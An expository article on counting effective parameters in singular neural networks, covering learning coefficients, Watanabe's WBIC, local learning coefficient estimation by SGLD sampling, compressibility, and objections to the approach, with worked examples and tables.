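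A network's Jacobian changes during training, so Allerbo and Schön averaged the complexity over training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduced the loss more. They calculated the complexity from 20 training images every fifth pass through the data, so the network results come from small samples. For networks with 20 hidden units, complexity fell briefly at the start of training and then rose. The rise is consistent with effective size growing as hidden units stop duplicating one another.

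## When redundancy breaks the quadratic approximation

Moody's Generalized Prediction Error (GPE) and MacKay's γ both assume that the error near the trained weights rises with the square of the distance from them. When weights are exactly redundant, the lowest points of the error surface form a line, or several lines that cross. A single line causes little trouble because the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in that direction, which adds nothing to either parameter count. Where lines cross, the Hessian can also be zero in directions where the error does rise, but at first more slowly than the square of the distance.

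Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different functions and the Hessian of the expected loss has no zero eigenvalues. They call any other model singular, and almost every neural network is singular.

### A cross instead of a bowl

The smallest example is f(x) = a·b·x, a network with one input, one linear hidden unit and no biases. If the true function is zero, any weights with a = 0 or b = 0 reproduce it, so the best weights form a cross along the a and b axes.

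The parameter count is 2, but at the centre, where a = b = 0, the Jacobian's columns bx and ax are both zero, so its rank is 0. The linearised GPE count and γ are also 0 there for any positive weight decay. The penalty should use 1, because the product a·b can be any slope, so least squares gives the same line as a regression with one weight and fits noise in one direction.

The derivatives are zero because changing one weight alone at the centre has no effect. Changing both by t changes the slope by t², so a step of 0.1 in each is enough to fit a noise slope of 0.01.

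At a = 1 and b = 0, the rank is correctly 1. But if λ is larger than |Σxy|, weight decay shrinks both weights to zero, as it does with small tanh weights early in training. GPE then gives 0 effective parameters, although different noise could have produced a nonzero slope.

Tanh networks with surplus units have similar crossings. Farrugia-Roberts describes the equivalent weights of a reducible network as a union of simple pieces. When the true function is zero, the pieces for v·tanh(wx) are the lines v = 0 and w = 0, which cross at the origin.

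### Measuring the volume of good weights

You can count effective parameters without derivatives by measuring how much of weight space is nearly optimal. Let the excess loss be the expected loss minus its minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose excess loss is at most ε. The count depends on how quickly V(ε) shrinks as ε does.

In a quadratic bowl with two weights, a and b, and excess loss a² + b², the weight settings with excess loss of at most ε fill a disk of radius √ε, so their volume V is πε. In a quadratic bowl with p weights, V is proportional to ε^(p/2).

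For a·b·x, choose units so that the excess loss is a²b², and let both weights range from −1 to 1. The condition is |ab| ≤ √ε. In the quarter where both weights are positive, b can take any value while a is below √ε, which gives an area of √ε. Beyond that, b can go up to √ε/a, and integrating from a = √ε to 1 adds √ε·½log(1/ε). The four quarters together give

V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The table shows V as a share of all the allowed weights.

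| Tolerance ε | Two useful weights, a² + b² | One idle weight, a² | Cross, a²b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000079 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000079 | 0.001 | 0.0079 |

For any loss with a convergent power series, V(ε) is approximately proportional to ε^c (log(1/ε))^(m−1) when ε is small. The exponent c is called the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The bowl has c = p/2 and m = 1, so 2c equals its parameter count, and we can use 2c as the effective count for other losses. The cross has c = ½ and m = 2, so its effective count is 1.

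If the loss is a product of even powers of the weights, the highest power determines c. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example w₁²w₂⁴, for which c is ¼. A theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that a change of variables can bring other losses into product form, though finding the right change is usually very hard.

The coefficient c is sometimes easy to compute. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives a small network with three weights and excess loss (ab + d)² + a²b⁴. Replacing d with e = ab + d turns the loss into e² + a²b⁴. The coefficients of terms that share no variables add, and here e² contributes ½ and a²b⁴ contributes ¼, so c = ¾. The network therefore has an effective count of 1.5, compared with 3 weights and a Hessian of rank 1.

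Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights without changing the function changes γ but not c. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of variables multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which does not affect the exponent.

### From volume to the Bayesian penalty

With n examples, the data can rule out weights whose excess loss is well above 1/n. The plausible weights therefore take up a share of the prior of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−c) (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of that share is the penalty in the evidence. Watanabe states the full result:

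−log evidence = n × (training loss at the best weights) + c log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded

Here the best weights minimize the expected loss, where the loss is the negative log-likelihood per example. Without redundancy, c is p/2 and m is 1, so the penalty is ½p log n, as in BIC.

The log log n term grows slowly, but it still matters at ordinary sample sizes. For a·b·x with 1,000 examples, the BIC penalty is 6.9, while the singular formula gives 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5, apart from the bounded term.

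You can't simply put c into BIC, because BIC uses the training loss at the fitted weights. Watanabe notes that in singular models this loss can be much further below the loss at the best weights than in regular models. The smaller penalty also depends on the prior being positive where the redundancy occurs. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at such points, and c is then at least p/2.

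### Networks with surplus hidden units

Mathematicians know c exactly for only a few kinds of network. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a bound for networks with one hidden layer. When there is one input, the bound equals the exact value that Miki Aoyagi had found earlier. For tanh units without biases, one output and a true function of zero, it gives these values at the point where all weights are zero:

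| Hidden units | Parameter count p | Effective count 2c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | 3 |
| 100 | 200 | 10 |

Kurumadani describes the effective count as the number of terms in the power series of tanh that the surplus units can cover, including fractions of a term. The terms x, x³ and x⁵ require 1, 3 and 5 units, and so on. Four units therefore cover the first two terms, and 100 units cover the first ten. Higher terms require more units because they depend on higher powers of the input weights. When those weights are small, the higher terms barely affect the output and the data hardly constrain them.

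With more inputs, the bound can be too high. A linear network with 2 inputs, 2 hidden units and 2 outputs has 8 weights. When the true function is zero, the bound gives c = 2, but the exact value is 1.5, so the effective count 2c is 3. The function has four free numbers, and least squares would fit noise with all four. The Bayesian count is lower because most of the weights that fit well give functions close to zero, which pulls Bayesian predictions towards the truth. Least squares doesn't have this pull, so 2c can be too small for the GPE penalty.

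Adding layers can reduce c. If L linear layers share a single weight w, the network computes w^L·x, its excess loss near zero is proportional to w^(2L), and c is 1/(2L). Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara found the same tendency in networks with repeated weights and polynomial activations (*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, 2026). Their algorithm is the first to calculate c exactly for any polynomial loss with two weights.

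The discount is easier to calculate where there are no special crossings. Graziani (2026) shows in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* that, for polynomial networks at well-behaved points, c is half the difference between the parameter count and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries.

### Estimating the evidence by sampling

The learning coefficient depends on the true function, which you don't know in practice. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) can be computed without knowing it. WBIC is the average of n times the training loss over weights drawn from a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n.

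If you raise the likelihood to a power β, the density of excess losses is roughly proportional to ε^(c−1) e^(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean c/(nβ), so n times the average excess loss is c/β. At β = 1/log n, this equals c log n, the main penalty in the evidence. Repeating the calculation at a second power gives c.

Watanabe tested both estimates on linear networks with 6 inputs, 6 outputs and 500 examples, where the true function needed 3 hidden units.

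| Hidden units | p/2 | True c | Average estimate of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

WBIC chose 3 hidden units in all 100 data sets. This is a weak test of its advantage over BIC, which would almost certainly have made the same choice, because the 2-unit network fitted far worse and BIC penalises surplus units more. But a fourth unit raised WBIC by only 6.8 on average, whereas the raw BIC penalty for that unit is 37.

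*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) reports that WBIC came closer than BIC to the theoretical evidence when models had too many parameters. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out that the average of WBIC lacks the log log n term. For a·b·x with 1,000 examples, the penalty is 1.5, and WBIC therefore overstates it by about 1.9.

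### The local learning coefficient of a trained network

WBIC averages over the whole weight space, which is impractical for a large network. Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient from the volume of good weights in a small region around one minimum. They estimate it as follows:

1. Train the network and record its training loss.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take many small steps. Each step combines a move down the loss gradient on a random batch, a pull back towards the trained weights and some random noise. The gradient is scaled so that the likelihood has the same power, 1/log n, as in WBIC.
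3. Discard the early steps, until the loss levels off, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at the trained weights and multiply by n/log n.

With 50,000 examples, the multiplier is about 4,620. If the loss averages 0.1 above its starting value, the estimate is 462, which corresponds to 924 effective parameters. Step 2 samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and each SGLD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

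It helps to work out what the method gives on an exact bowl. Multiply each eigenvalue of the Hessian by n/log n to get hᵢ, and let κ be the strength of the pull. Then

2 × estimate = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + κ)

This is MacKay's sum for γ, with the pull in place of weight decay, so the estimate adds information beyond that sum only where the loss is not quadratic. When weights are almost redundant, the exact c still counts the corresponding direction in full, however small its eigenvalue, as the Jacobian rank does, while the estimate counts it as a fraction that depends on κ.

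### Accuracy where the true value is known

Estimates of c can be tested on networks with many linear layers, because Aoyagi derived a formula for their c. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 such networks, with roughly 1,000 to 100 million weights. The estimates closely followed the true values across this range. They were also accurate at minima found by gradient descent, as is done in practice.

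Lau and colleagues ran this test under favourable conditions, using artificial data with almost no noise and tuning the sampler separately for each range of network sizes. A few runs still diverged. No formula gives the true value for ordinary large networks, so this test can't show whether the estimates have the right absolute size there.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compares five samplers on linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. The best was a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight. Existing proofs that such samplers converge assume that the gradient grows at most about linearly with distance. With two or more linear layers the gradient grows faster, so the proofs don't apply, and nobody has explained why the local estimates work.

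### What happens during training

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and estimated c at regular intervals. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses fell to about zero. Stronger weight decay also lowered the estimates. They repeated each run with five random seeds and removed a few negative or divergent estimates by hand. They recommend comparing these values only between networks with the same settings.

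The estimate can also mark stages of learning. Lau and colleagues describe a small-network experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the loss fell in steps while c rose in steps, as you would expect if hidden units start as duplicates and separate one group at a time. Kurumadani reports that Hoogland and colleagues tracked c while training transformers and found stages that often coincided with interpretable changes inside the network.

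### Compressibility

A network with a low c has many nearby settings with similar loss, so it should tolerate more rounding of its weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive an approximate rule for the number of bits needed per weight:

bits per weight ≈ (c/p) log₂(1/ε)

where ε is the loss increase you will accept. They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. For each training checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, and they estimated c separately. Later checkpoints had higher estimates and needed more levels. Over a large part of training, a straight line fitted the relationship with R² = 0.98.

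This supports the estimates at a scale where no exact value exists, but less strongly than one might infer from the R². The rule makes c proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the straight line relates c to the number of levels itself. The rule is also meant for small tolerances, and a loss increase of 0.5 is large. Both quantities rise during training, so other things that change steadily with training could produce a similar fit.

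### An effective parameter count at a chosen scale

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) wanted to count the weights that matter to what a network computes. They identified three obstacles to using c directly: two different functions can have the same training loss, real networks are often not at a minimum, and c accounts only for exact redundancy.

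Their behavioral loss deals with the first two. It is the average squared difference between a changed network's outputs and the original's on the training data. The original weights are always a minimum, and the loss is zero only if the outputs are identical.

For the third, they measure the rate at which volume shrinks at a chosen tolerance ε, without letting ε go to zero:

effective parameter count = 2 × d log V / d log ε

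For a loss of 0.01w² + w⁴, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. The fourth-power term dominates at tolerances well above 0.0001, so the count is ½ there, and the squared term dominates at tolerances well below it, where the count is 1. In the a·b·x example, the formula gives 0.70 at ε = 0.01 and 0.87 at ε = 0.000001, approaching 1 slowly as ε shrinks.

The count therefore depends on ε, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem. They suggest choosing ε to suit the question, for example by basing it on the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

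### Objections and replies

Watanabe's theorem describes the limit of unlimited data, and a network trained on a finite sample may be far from that limit. Convergence is slow even in the a·b·x example, which has only two weights. One can respond by measuring at a finite tolerance or, as Lau and colleagues do, by treating the estimates as relative. The theorem also assumes independent examples, which running text does not provide. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe removing that assumption as an open research direction.

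A second objection is that the theory is Bayesian, while networks learn by gradient descent, which ends at a single point. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with lower c. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this preference is proved only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it holds for gradient descent too. Their ResNet results are consistent with that, but a correlation between lower c and higher accuracy doesn't show that training favours low c.

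The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler doesn't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. A strong pull toward the starting point outweighs the loss gradient, while a weak one can let the sampler reach a point with lower loss and produce a negative estimate. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the pull "ad-hoc" and proposes another way to measure local volume that needs fewer samples and works away from minima.

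Users of the method have responded with checks. Lau and colleagues recommend monitoring a measure of numerical error and continuing until the loss is truly flat. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets the strength of the pull toward the minimum so that sampling covers that minimum without reaching neighbouring ones. Urdshals and colleagues propose compressibility as an independent check, but they still list sensitivity to settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values as the main limitations.

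Skalse (2023) raised a more basic objection, that a bias towards low c can't explain why networks learn simple functions, because c measures simplicity only relative to the model. Lau and colleagues agree, and give the example of a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Here c is ½ at f₁ and 1/16 at f₂, so a Bayesian learner with this model favours the lookup table. They consider the example contrived, since the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a parameter that mixes two ready-made functions. They leave for future work whether c tracks simplicity in a way that doesn't depend on the architecture.
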